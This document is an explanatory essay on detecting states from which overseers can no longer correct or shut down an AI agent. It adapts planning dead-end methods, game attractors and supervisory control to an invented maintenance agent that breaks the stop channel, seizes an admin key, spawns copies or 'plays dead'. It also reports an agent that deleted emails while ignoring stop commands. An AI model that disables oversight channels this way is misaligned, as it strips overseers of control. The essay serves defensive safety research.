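# Detecting states from which humans can no longer correct an AI agent

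## What do correction, shutdown and a dead end mean?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or running commands on a server, mostly without a person approving each step. Its overseers are the people entitled to stop or change it, and they can usually do so at any moment. But an agent with enough access can remove this ability, for example by disabling the channel that carries the stop command or by starting copies of itself elsewhere. Some of these actions may leave the overseers with no way to regain it.

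In automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find sequences of actions leading to a goal, a dead end is a state from which no such sequence exists. Researchers have developed many methods for detecting dead ends and for proving that a state is one. If the goal is for overseers to stop or change the agent, then a permanent loss of human control is also a dead end, and the same methods might detect it in advance.

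### Corrigibility

An agent's disposition to accept correction goes by the name of corrigibility. The usual statement of it comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They studied a small model in which the agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent picks whatever actions it expects to score best on a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. The programmers have written a first version of that function for the task, and it may contain mistakes. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrected function with five properties:

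1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its task.

The ban on provoking a shutdown is needed because a designer might try to meet the other requirements by making shutdown very rewarding. The agent would then have a reason to misbehave until somebody pressed the button. The requirement about successors covers cases like an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If that software ignores the stop signal, the agent can obey it and shut down while the machines keep running. Without the last requirement, an agent that never did anything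 would pass. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements, and they saw a tension between the last two because it is unclear how much of its task an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors stoppable.

All five properties concern what the agent has reason to do, which is separate from what the overseers are able to do. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that people could shut down even if it had reason to resist, because it has no means of interfering. Conversely, an agent with no reason to resist might delete a configuration file that the stop command happens to depend on. Dead-end methods address the overseers' remaining options. In principle, they need no theory of the agent's motives, though they do need some assumption about its behaviour.

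### Shutdown is the simplest correction

Soares and colleagues called shutdown "a brute form of correction" and studied it as a small, tractable case. They define corrigibility more broadly. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley's problem is narrower. The agent should shut down when a button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the requirement further, to shutting down on request in specified circumstances.

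Practical guidance tends to define correction broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), interruptibility means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should also provide a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the workflow. Replacing an agent's goal is another correction short of shutdown, and *Corrigibility Transformation* constructs goals that give the agent no reason to block the replacement.

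Overseers may be able to stop an agent but not redirect it, for example if they have a working off-switch but have lost the password they need to change its instructions. "Correction" therefore covers several possible goals, each with its own dead ends, and anyone looking for dead ends has to specify which goal they mean. Shutdown is the easiest goal to define because it either happens or it doesn't. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models it as a state that the agent cannot leave.

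### Losing control for a while, and for good

A dead end for correction is a permanent loss of control over the agent, so a failed stop command is not enough to show that one has been reached. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how an alignment director at Meta watched an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, start deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. Stop commands from her phone had no effect. She had to end the process from her computer, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. This was not a dead end, despite the permanent damage, because she regained control once she reached the computer.

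Existing definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether it has to last. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which the Gmail case arguably meets. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus required "no clear path to regaining control", which the Gmail case does not meet. A dead end is stricter than either definition because it leaves no path at all, not even an unclear one.

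Stix and colleagues grade cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their lowest grade, Deviation, covers events that are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. For lack of better data, they used one economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two always rise and fall together on their graph. The graph therefore has no place for an agent that nobody can ever stop but that has so far done little damage. A dead-end detector should catch such an agent, preferably before it does serious damage.

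According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some loss of control is common, and people can recover from a loss that AI causes only if other systems remain to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, sets a similar design rule: the deployment must not create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown "at any point during operation". This rule is stricter than requiring that a system have no dead ends. A system without dead ends may still need several repairs before anyone can stop it, and an agent can delete many emails in that time.

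### A maintenance agent with eight states

In an invented example, a maintenance agent runs on a company's servers, and the operators there oversee it. The system's state depends on whether the stop channel works, whether the operators hold the admin key, and whether a second copy of the agent is running. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states.

In each round the operators move first and the agent second. The operators can stop everything if the channel works and there is no second copy. They can also wait, or use the key to repair the channel or remove the copy. The agent can idle, break the channel, take the key, start a copy or hand the key back. A successful stop ends the process, so the agent gets no further move.

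| State | Stop channel works | Operators hold the key | Second copy running | Operator moves that change something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | stop |
| 2 | yes | no | no | stop |
| 3 | no | yes | no | repair the channel |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | remove the copy |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | repair the channel, remove the copy |
| 6 | no | no | no | none |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | none |
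| 8 | no | no | yes | none |

The process starts in state 1. The Gmail case resembles state 3 because the usual way of stopping the agent had failed, but the director could still stop it using her computer, which corresponds to the admin key.

### The same example in planning notation

A planning program needs these rules in a fixed form. The standard one is STRIPS, which goes back to work by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson in 1971. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, give the definitions. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action consists of three lists: its preconditions, which must all be true before anyone can take it, the facts it adds, and the facts it deletes. Taking action *o* in state *S* gives the new state

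Result(*S*, *o*) = (*S* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*), provided that pre(*o*) ⊆ *S*.

Taking an action adds some facts to the state, deletes others, and leaves the rest unchanged. An action is available only if all its preconditions hold.

| Who moves | Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | stop everything | channel, alone | stopped | – |
| Operators | repair the channel | key | channel | – |
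| Operators | remove the copy | key | alone | copy |
| Operators | wait | – | – | – |
| Agent | idle | – | – | – |
| Agent | break the channel | – | – | channel |
| Agent | take the key | – | – | key |
| Agent | start a copy | – | copy | alone |
| Agent | hand the key back | – | key | – |

The fact "alone" is the opposite of "copy". It is needed because a STRIPS precondition can only require a fact to be true, not false. An action whose effect already holds, such as taking a key that the agent already has, changes nothing.

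A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, which is a set of facts that should all become true. Here the goal is {stopped}. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that contains the goal. If the agent idles throughout, the operators have a three-move plan from state 5, which is {key, copy}. They repair the channel, which gives {key, copy, channel}, then remove the copy, which gives {key, channel, alone}, and finally stop the agent, which adds "stopped".

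If the agent instead takes the key straight after the repair, the process is in state 7 and the plan has failed. A plan is a fixed list of actions, which suits cases where the planner chooses every action and knows every result. When someone else also acts, or chance affects what happens, the planner needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An example for the operators is "stop if you can; otherwise remove a copy, otherwise repair the channel, otherwise wait". The agent's behaviour can also be written as a policy.

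When a repair sometimes fails, or a copy sometimes crashes, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Time moves in steps, and each pair of a state and an action determines a probability for every possible next state. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, an MDP also has a reward function, as Thornley points out. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This assumption is restrictive for an agent built on a language model, because its behaviour may depend on the whole transcript of what it has read and done. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by mapping each transcript to one of finitely many abstract states, and by assuming that the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the action. The results therefore depend on which facts are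 used to define the states. If the operators' ability to repair the channel depended on something outside the three facts above, no calculation on the eight states would reveal it.

Hoffmann and Nebel define a dead end as a state that some sequence of actions reaches from the start, but from which no sequence reaches the goal. Many uses of the term drop the requirement that the state be reachable. That seems sensible for a running agent, since an intruder or a hardware fault may put the system in a state that nobody planned for. The other requirement needs adjusting because one planner picks all the actions in an ordinary planning task, whereas the operators here pick only half of the moves. An uncorrectable state is therefore a dead end with respect to the operators' goal of correcting the agent, under a stated assumption about how the agent behaves. In the example, between zero and six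 states are uncorrectable, depending on the assumption.

### Two fields that rarely met

Planning researchers cared about dead ends because they can make a search fail. FF, the program that Hoffmann and Nebel describe, outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the field's 2000 competition. Its main search method never takes back an action, so a dead end can make it fail, and FF then starts over with a slower, exhaustive search. A planner loses only computing time this way, but an agent on a live server can't start over.

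Research on corrigibility began much later than planning research, and separately from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, called it "a new problem area" in *New paper* (2014), which announced the work by Soares and colleagues. They cited work on decision theory, philosophy and an experiment with evolved circuits, but no planning papers. They hoped to design agents with no incentive to resist correction, and considered it unwise to build an agent that has that incentive but cannot act on it. Given that aim, they had no obvious reason to catalogue states from which overseers cannot recover. The topic has since become partly experimental. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of an agent's activity into shutdown tests, cites work by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish on shutdown resistance in leading language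 models.

Ten literature searches found no work that applies a dead-end detector to the loss of human oversight. The searches did not cover supervisory control, the part of control engineering in which one program blocks another's moves, or "traps" in reinforcement learning, which are situations a learner cannot escape, so something close may well exist there. Control theory has a parallel notion. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses the "losing set", the states from which no choice of control keeps a system safe indefinitely. It is about avoiding bad states forever, whereas a planner's task is to reach a good state once.

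Several works on AI agents come close to defining a dead end. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent a separate, high-priority score for keeping its off-switch working. A state passes his test if the agent ends up off after waiting and receiving the command to turn off. This test covers only one step. In the example, states 1 and 2 pass and the other six fail, although in states 3, 4 and 5 the operators still have the key and may be able to recover. The single-step version of the score also penalises any change in the test's expected result, so it penalises an agent as much for restoring a broken switch as for breaking one. The LessWrong post *corrigibility much more detail than anyone wants to read* counts the states another agent can still reach and rewards the first agent for keeping that count high. But in one of its examples, the best move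 gives up one of those states for a gain of two in the first agent's own score. If the state given up were the one in which the first agent is off, the count would barely change.

Two other proposals address the loss of human control but don't provide a way to detect when correction is no longer possible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) includes a theorem that humans can keep the largest share of control if their approval is required for irreversible actions, the release of critical resources and any expansion of the system. It doesn't provide a way to identify which actions are irreversible. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) models the loss of civilian control over AI systems, but its worked model has no action for shutting down an agent.

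The closest match is probably the work on runtime certificates, which computes what a tool-using agent can reach and allows only permitted actions. It assumes that a halt command works from every state that is neither unsafe nor already final. Labelling every state in which stopping fails as unsafe would satisfy this assumption, but unsafe states are permanent in that framework, so states 3, 4 and 5 would count as lost while the operators still held the key.

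## When is a state one from which humans cannot correct the agent?

Whether the operators can still correct the maintenance agent depends on what the agent does between their moves. In state 3, for example, the stop channel is broken and the operators hold the key. They can repair the channel, but the agent moves before they can use it.

Four assumptions about the agent's behaviour give quite different answers for the same eight states:

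- A helpful agent makes whatever moves the operators need from it.
- A passive agent may do anything before the operators start to correct it, but idles once they start.
- A random agent keeps acting during the correction, and picks each move by chance from idling, breaking the channel, taking the key and starting a copy.
- An opposing agent picks its moves so that the operators never succeed.

### A helpful agent and a passive one

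If the agent is helpful, the operators can in effect plan its moves as well as their own, so the problem becomes an ordinary planning task. The worst case is state 8, where the channel is broken, the agent has the key and a copy is running. The operators wait, and the agent hands the key back. They then repair the channel, remove the copy and stop everything, while the agent idles between their moves. States 6 and 7 take one fewer repair, and in the other five states the agent only has to idle. The operators can therefore correct a helpful agent from any of the eight states.

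This result depends on the agent having a move that returns the key. If it had destroyed the key, states 6, 7 and 8 would be uncorrectable even with a helpful agent. A state that is uncorrectable with a helpful agent is uncorrectable with any agent, so alarms that assume a helpful agent are never false. But that assumes much of what overseers want to find out. An agent that shuts down on request, which is all that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* requires, could stay in state 6 and keep the key, since no request would reach it.

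With a passive agent, only the operators' moves affect the outcome once correction begins. From state 3, they repair the channel and stop the agent. From state 4, they remove the copy and stop the agent. From state 5, they repair the channel and remove the copy before stopping the agent. In states 6, 7 and 8, the key is gone and the channel is broken, a copy is running, or both. The operators can then only wait, which changes nothing, so only these three states are uncorrectable.

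Planning researchers study the same situation under the name Stackelberg planning, mainly for computer security. A leader carries out a whole plan, then a follower tries to reach a goal without further interference. The leader wants to make that goal as hard as possible to reach. In the example, the agent is the leader and the operators are the follower. If the agent does nothing from state 1, the operators need one move to stop it. If it breaks the channel or starts a copy, they need two. With two moves, such as taking the key and then breaking the channel, the agent can make itself impossible to stop.

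Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, worked out how hard it is to tell whether the leader can do this. In general the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning, but in some restricted cases it is harder than ordinary planning. If every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false, a program can quickly tell whether an ordinary plan exists, but the leader's problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Checking whether overseers can recover from a given state may therefore be much easier than checking whether an agent could bring about a state from which they can't.

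### An agent that moves at random

A random agent keeps moving while the operators work, so their moves no longer have a single result. The usual model for this is fully observable nondeterministic planning, or FOND planning, in which each action has a set of possible outcomes and the planner sees which one occurred. An operator move and the agent's reply can then count as one action:

| State | Operators' move | Possible next states |
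| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | stop | stopped |
| 1 | wait | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | stop | stopped |
| 2 | wait | 2, 6, 7 |
| 3 | repair the channel | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | wait | 3, 5, 6 |
| 4 | remove the copy | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | wait | 4, 5, 7 |
| 5 | repair the channel | 4, 5, 7 |
| 5 | remove the copy | 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | wait | 5, 8 |
| 6 | wait | 6, 8 |
| 7 | wait | 7, 8 |
| 8 | wait | 8 |

Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, give an algorithm that finds all the dead ends in such a table. It starts with an empty list of dead ends and repeats two steps until the list stops growing:

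1. Remove every action that has at least one outcome on the list.
2. Add every state from which no path of remaining actions leads to the goal.

In the first round the list is empty, so step 1 removes nothing. Step 2 then adds states 6, 7 and 8, from which the table has no path to "stopped". In the second round, step 1 removes waiting in states 2, 3 and 4, because it can lead to state 6 or 7. It also removes all three actions in state 5, because repairing the channel may lead to state 7, removing the copy may lead to state 6, and waiting may lead to state 8. State 5 then has no actions left, so step 2 adds it. The third round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops with states 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the list. Hofmann and Geffner prove that the method is sound and complete, meaning it reports every dead end and nothing else.

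So four states are uncorrectable if success must be certain. State 5 is one of them, although the operators might well succeed from there. They have two things to fix, and whichever they fix first, the agent may take the key before they fix the other.

A method that needs less computation would treat each outcome as a separate action and let the planner choose between them. Every dead end it found would be real, but it would miss some, including state 5, because the planner would choose the outcomes in which the agent leaves the key alone. In one of Hofmann and Geffner's test problems, a person has to get from one island to another, and can either swim, at the risk of drowning, or clear monkeys off a bridge and walk. If swimming were the only way across, the planner would choose the outcome in which the person doesn't drown, so the method would miss that dead end too.

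### What fairness assumes

State 3 is not on the list, although the agent may break the channel again right after a repair. Hofmann and Geffner require a policy to reach the goal only on fair runs. Every finite run is fair. An infinite run is fair if, whenever the planner takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. If the operators keep repairing the channel in state 3 and removing the copy in state 4, then on a fair run the agent must eventually idle or take the key after one of these moves. Either way, the channel works and no copy is running, so the operators can stop the agent. Fairness doesn't limit how long this takes.

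Fairness is a reasonable assumption for outcomes that really are random. Geffner and Geffner (2018) point out in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* that the policies that solve a nondeterministic problem under fairness are exactly those that reach the goal with probability 1 in the corresponding MDP. The probabilities don't matter as long as none is zero.

But this makes the result very sensitive to which moves the model includes. Suppose the random agent may also hand the key back. Waiting in state 6, 7 or 8 can then lead to the operators recovering the key, so every state has a path to the goal in the algorithm's first round, and the algorithm stops with an empty list. This one extra move reduces the count from four to zero, even if the agent makes it only once in a million rounds. Modellers should probably leave out favourable moves they have no evidence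 for.

Fairness also allows an agent to resist a good deal along the way. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* similarly defines shutdown so that an agent may resist for a while as long as it shuts down later.

The fairness assumption fails if the agent purposefully opposes correction. If the agent breaks the channel after every repair, the run stays in state 3 forever and the other outcomes never occur. The algorithm ignores this run because it is unfair. The same thing might happen with an agent that isn't hostile, such as a maintenance agent that undoes each repair because its instructions include restoring an old configuration file on every pass.

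A "strong-cyclic" solution reaches the goal on all fair runs. A "strong" solution reaches it within a bounded number of steps whatever happens, which is the right requirement if an adversary picks the outcomes. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single definition covers both: all fair runs must reach the goal, and against an adversary every run counts as fair.

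Real systems are likely to contain both kinds of uncertainty. A repair command might fail by chance because of a network fault, but the agent's response to a successful repair may not be random. Geffner and Geffner handle this with "dual" planning, in which the modeller marks some actions as fair and others as adversarial. In their example, a player and an adversary face each other across a grid with three rows and two columns, and the player has to reach the adversary's side. The player's vertical moves cover a random distance of up to two cells, and the adversary moves at most one cell per turn. The player keeps moving up and down until the two are two rows apart, then crosses. This works against any adversary, but only because the player's moves are fair. Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditional assumptions, in which one set of actions is fair only if the planner takes actions from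 another set finitely often. For example, a restart might eventually succeed provided that nobody keeps redeploying the server.

### An agent that opposes correction

Against an opposing agent, correction becomes a game. In a reachability game two players, conventionally Eve and Adam, move a token around a graph. Eve wins if the token ever reaches a target, and Adam wins if it never does. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Reachability Games*, give the standard calculation of the positions from which Eve can force a win. They call this set the attractor of the target *T*, and it grows in steps:

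Attr⁰ = *T*

Attrⁱ⁺¹ = Attrⁱ ∪ {Eve's positions with at least one move into Attrⁱ} ∪ {Adam's positions whose moves all lead into Attrⁱ}

The calculation ends when a step adds nothing. Eve needs only one good move, whereas Adam must have no way out.

In the example, the operators play Eve and the target is "stopped". The first step adds states 1 and 2, where the operators can stop the agent at once. The next step would add positions in which it is the agent's turn and every move leads to state 1 or 2, but there are none, because the agent can break the channel if it works and no copy is running, and can idle otherwise. The attractor therefore contains only states 1 and 2, and the other six states are uncorrectable. In state 3 the agent breaks the channel after every repair, and in state 4 it starts a new copy after every removal.

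The positions outside the attractor form what *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) defines as a trap for Eve. None of her moves leaves the set, and Adam always has at least one move that stays inside it. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls this a closed set. Adam may still leave by mistake. If the agent responded to a repair in state 3 by taking the key, it would land in state 2, and the operators would stop it. So "uncorrectable" here means that the operators can't force a correction, though they may still get one if the agent plays badly.

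Such traps are easy to miss in testing. Thorsten Rauber and colleagues describe this problem in board-game programs in ICAPS's *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Heuristics and Search* (2014). A state is "at risk" if the player to move has a move that gives the opponent a forced win. A trap is "shallow" if the forced win is short, typically three to seven moves, so an exhaustive search finds it. Programs that judge positions by simulating many games often overlook shallow traps because they spend much of their time on states far beyond them. Chess has shallow traps and Go doesn't, which may explain why exhaustive search was better at chess and simulation was better at Go.

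State 1 is at risk in this sense. If the operators wait, an opposing agent breaks the channel, and the operators can no longer force a stop. Yet if someone tested state 3 with a random agent and patient operators, practically every trial would end in a successful stop. Tests that sample typical behaviour therefore provide little evidence about what an opposing agent could do.

The count of six uncorrectable states also depends on timing. If the operators could make two moves before each reply by the agent, they could repair the channel and stop everything from state 3, or remove the copy and stop everything from state 4. From state 5 they could repair the channel and remove the copy, after which no single move by the agent leads anywhere worse than state 3 or 4. Only states 6, 7 and 8 would remain uncorrectable, the same three as with a passive agent. In this example, an opposing agent makes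 more states uncorrectable than a passive one only because it can respond quickly enough. A single command that repairs the channel and stops the agent would help more than a better detector.

The game gets harder when overseers want several things, such as recovering the agent's logs and then shutting it down. Bose and colleagues study games in which Eve has to visit several targets in any order. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete in general, but takes only polynomial time if each target is a single position. In one of their examples, Eve can guarantee visiting two targets, but Adam decides which two, so she can promise at most one particular target in advance. Overseers might likewise be able to guarantee that they can make some correction without knowing in advance which one.

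A detector also needs a target that the agent can't fake. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes "playing dead", in which an agent moves to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave again. In the attractor calculation, the game ends when it reaches the target. If "stopped" includes a dormant process that can restart, even states 1 and 2 may be uncorrectable.

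### Correctable now and correctable throughout

In state 2, the agent holds the key, the channel works and no copy is running. The operators can stop the agent immediately, so the state is correctable under all four assumptions. But if they wait and the agent breaks the channel, they are in state 6. A check on the present state alone would raise no alarm until then, when the operators could get the key only if the agent chose to give it to them.

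Overseers usually want the stronger property that correction stays reachable from every state the agent may enter. Soares and colleagues asked for a version of this, an agent that preserves its programmers' ability to correct it. Supervisory control theory has a close equivalent called non-blocking. The designer marks certain states, and a system is non-blocking if it can reach a marked state from every state it can enter. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) contrasts this with liveness, which guarantees that the system will repeatedly return to a marked state. For correction, non-blocking is closer to what a company wants, since it wants its agent to keep working and only needs the option of stopping it.

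Not everyone thinks such options are worth proving. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed a method for proving that something is "always possibly" true in *Proving Possibility Properties*, but has since commented on the paper's web page that nobody should want such a property as a standard of correctness. In his view, what matters is that a system never produces a wrong answer and eventually produces a right one, and it isn't interesting that it might produce a right one. The newsletter Computer Things mostly agrees that possibility is less useful, but its favourite example of where it matters is a man who can't shut down his computer because the system preferences program keeps interrupting.

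Lamport's objection seems right for a helpful agent. In state 6 the agent might hand back the key, but the operators cannot act on that possibility. The objection is much weaker for a passive agent, because the operators can carry out any possible correction whenever they choose. The standing requirement is therefore useful only if the assumption behind "reachable" holds. Verification researchers had the same problem with systems that interact with an unpredictable environment, and they addressed it with module checking. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) explains that module checking requires the system to meet its specification however the environment behaves.

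Once someone has fixed the assumption and worked out which states are uncorrectable, the standing requirement becomes a rule that the agent must never enter any of them. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a specific move, so a guard program can check each move before allowing it.

Without a guard, the agent in the example can reach state 8 from any state in at most three moves, so no state meets the standing requirement unless the agent is helpful. In Stackelberg planning terms, the requirement holds for a passive agent exactly when the leader has no plan that puts the follower's goal out of reach. To meet the requirement, someone has to take moves away from the agent. Supervisory control does this with a supervisor, a program that disables some of the system's events. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular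 Supervisors* (2020) describes the usual aim as a supervisor that keeps the system safe and non-blocking and is maximally permissive, meaning that it disables no more than it has to.

For the maintenance agent, the most permissive rules are short:

| Assumed agent | States it may enter | Moves the guard blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 1 to 5 | taking the key while the channel is broken or a copy is running; breaking the channel or starting a copy while holding the key |
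| Random | 1 to 4 | any move that leaves two of the three safeguards missing |
| Opposing | 1 and 2 | breaking the channel; starting a copy |

The three safeguards are the working channel, the operators' key and the absence of a copy of the agent. Even the strictest rule lets the agent take the key, because the operators don't need it while the channel works and no copy exists.

That changes if the channel can also fail by itself. A supervisor can disable only controllable events, and a hardware fault isn't one. In state 2 a fault would lead directly to state 6, so a guard for a passive agent has to keep the agent out of state 2 as well. The remaining states, 1, 3, 4 and 5, are exactly those in which the operators hold the key, so the rule becomes "never take the key", which is stricter and easier to remember.

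Adding a guard can also change which states are uncorrectable. State 5 is uncorrectable with a random agent only because the agent may take the key at the wrong moment. The guard designed for a passive agent blocks that move, so with it in place the operators can eventually stop a random agent that starts in state 5. Anyone who installs a guard should therefore recalculate the list of uncorrectable states, or the guard will keep blocking moves that have become harmless.

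### Choosing an assumption

A detector can be wrong in two ways. It may raise a false alarm in a state from which the overseers could have corrected the agent, or it may miss a state from which they can't. In the example the errors look like this:

| Assumption | Uncorrectable states | False alarms if the agent is really passive | Misses if the agent really opposes correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
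| Helpful | none | 0 | 6 |
| Passive | 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Random | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposing | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 0 |

Part of this order holds in general, provided the agent can idle. Any state that is uncorrectable with a helpful agent is then also uncorrectable with a passive one, and any state that is uncorrectable with a passive agent is also uncorrectable with an opposing one. Random agents have no fixed place between helpful and opposing ones, since adding a single favourable move can change where they fall.

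When deciding in advance what an agent may do, it seems best to make the opposing assumption, that the agent might interfere with correction. Permissions have to hold for behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and researchers already study shutdown resistance in leading language models, so it would be rash to rely on the agent not to interfere. This stricter rule also blocks some useful work. An agent that maintains servers may have good reasons to restart the service that carries the stop command, or to run a second process for an hour, and the guard forbids both. A company could have a person do these jobs, or give the operators a faster way to stop the agent so that the stricter rule is no longer necessary.

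The same assumption would make a poor alarm for daily use. Every outage of the stop channel puts the system in state 3, and most outages have nothing to do with the agent. Operators who get an "uncorrectable" alarm each time and then fix the channel will soon ignore the alarm. An alarm that assumes a passive agent stays silent in state 3 and sounds in state 6, when operators can no longer repair the system, but by then the warning is late. It would make sense to treat states 3, 4 and 5 as needing urgent repair, not as lost, and to switch to assuming that the agent opposes correction as soon as it undoes a repair.

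Modelling helpful agents has a narrower use, once the operators have lost the key. They can then use the calculation to check whether asking the agent to return it could work, or whether they need something outside the model, such as cutting the power. The random assumption suits faults and crashes, but it needs the most care because it treats a persistent opponent as a run of bad luck that must end.

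Under all four assumptions, the operators want to stop the agent, so the counts don't change if the agent persuades them not to. The calculations also go through the states one by one. Bose and colleagues note that computing an attractor takes time proportional to the number of possible moves. That is trivial for eight states, but each additional fact doubles the number of states, and thirty facts give more than a billion.

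## How do planning programs find states from which a goal is out of reach?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. If that corner isn't a marked square, the puzzle can no longer be solved. A program that doesn't recognise this dead end may try every possible arrangement of the other boxes, of which there may be millions.

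In a large task, a detector has to check whether a state is a dead end without exploring everything that could follow it. Most detectors do this by solving an easier version of the task.

### Solving an easier version of the task

In planning research, a relaxation is an easier version of a task that keeps every plan that works in the real task and may add plans that don't. If the relaxation has no plan from some state, the real task has none, so the state is a dead end. Detectors that use this test are therefore sound, meaning that every state they flag is a dead end. They are usually incomplete, because they miss dead ends from which the relaxation still has a plan.

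The delete relaxation is a simplified version of a planning problem in which actions add facts but never remove any. This lets a program collect every fact that could become true from a given state, stopping when it finds nothing new. If a goal fact is missing from the collection, the state is a dead end. Researchers call this test h1, where "h" stands for heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal. The estimate is infinite when a goal fact is missing.

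Suppose the maintenance agent never hands the key back. None of its other moves helps the operators, so the dead ends are states 6, 7 and 8, the same as for a passive agent. In state 6 the key is gone and the channel is broken. No action adds the key, so the repair never becomes available and the channel never works again, even if no action deletes anything. The h1 test therefore identifies state 6 as a dead end, and states 7 and 8 for similar reasons.

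The h1 test can miss dead ends when a resource can run out. Suppose the key is a single-use code, and repairing the channel and removing the copy each require one. State 5 has a broken channel and a running copy, so it is now a dead end, because the operators need two codes and have only one. The h1 test misses this because the first repair doesn't delete the code in the relaxation, so the operators can use it again.

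In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) used proofs to determine how common such misses are in 30 standard planning domains, which are families of tasks with the same kinds of actions. Twenty of the domains have no dead ends. The delete relaxation recognises every dead end in four others and can miss some in the remaining six. One of those six is Mystery, a transport domain with fuel that can't be replaced, where the relaxation still finds a plan after the trucks have used too much. Another is Airport, where the relaxation lets two planes that are blocking each other pass straight through each other.

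A stronger test, h2, works out which pairs of facts can become true together. In state 5 with a single-use code, the goal needs both a working channel and no copy. Whichever fault the operators fix first, that fix uses up the code they need for the second. The pair is therefore out of reach, and h2 reports state 5. This takes more computation than h1, but much less than listing every state, since thirty facts form only 435 pairs.

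Checking pairs isn't always enough either. With three faults and two single-use codes, the operators can fix any two faults but not all three, so every pair of goal facts looks reachable and h2 misses the dead end. h3, which tests triples, would find it, but would miss the dead end with four faults and three codes. Haslum's *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* describes a procedure that doesn't require choosing a size in advance. It solves a relaxation, checks whether the resulting plan works in the real task, and strengthens the relaxation if it doesn't. If the real task has no plan, the procedure eventually reaches a relaxation that has none, but the relaxation may grow exponentially before then.

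### Leaving out part of the state

Another way to simplify a task is to ignore some of its variables. A pattern database keeps only a chosen set, called the pattern. Before the search, the program works out every state of this smaller task and stores the dead ends. During the search, it looks up each new state's values for the pattern's variables. If they match a stored dead end, the full state is also a dead end.

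For the maintenance agent, a pattern with only the channel and the key has four states. One of them, "channel broken, key gone", cannot lead to a working channel, so this pattern identifies states 6 and 8 as dead ends. A pattern with the copy and the key identifies states 7 and 8. Together, the two patterns find all the dead ends if the key is reusable. If the key is a single-use code, they miss state 5, because each pattern contains only one fault and one code.

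Merge-and-shrink takes every variable into account, at least partly. The program starts with a small map for each variable that shows how its value can change, then merges the maps two at a time. When a map gets too large, the program shrinks it by treating several states as one. This can create false paths but can't remove a real one, so the method is sound. It is also complete if the program combines states only when doing so doesn't change which of them can reach the goal.

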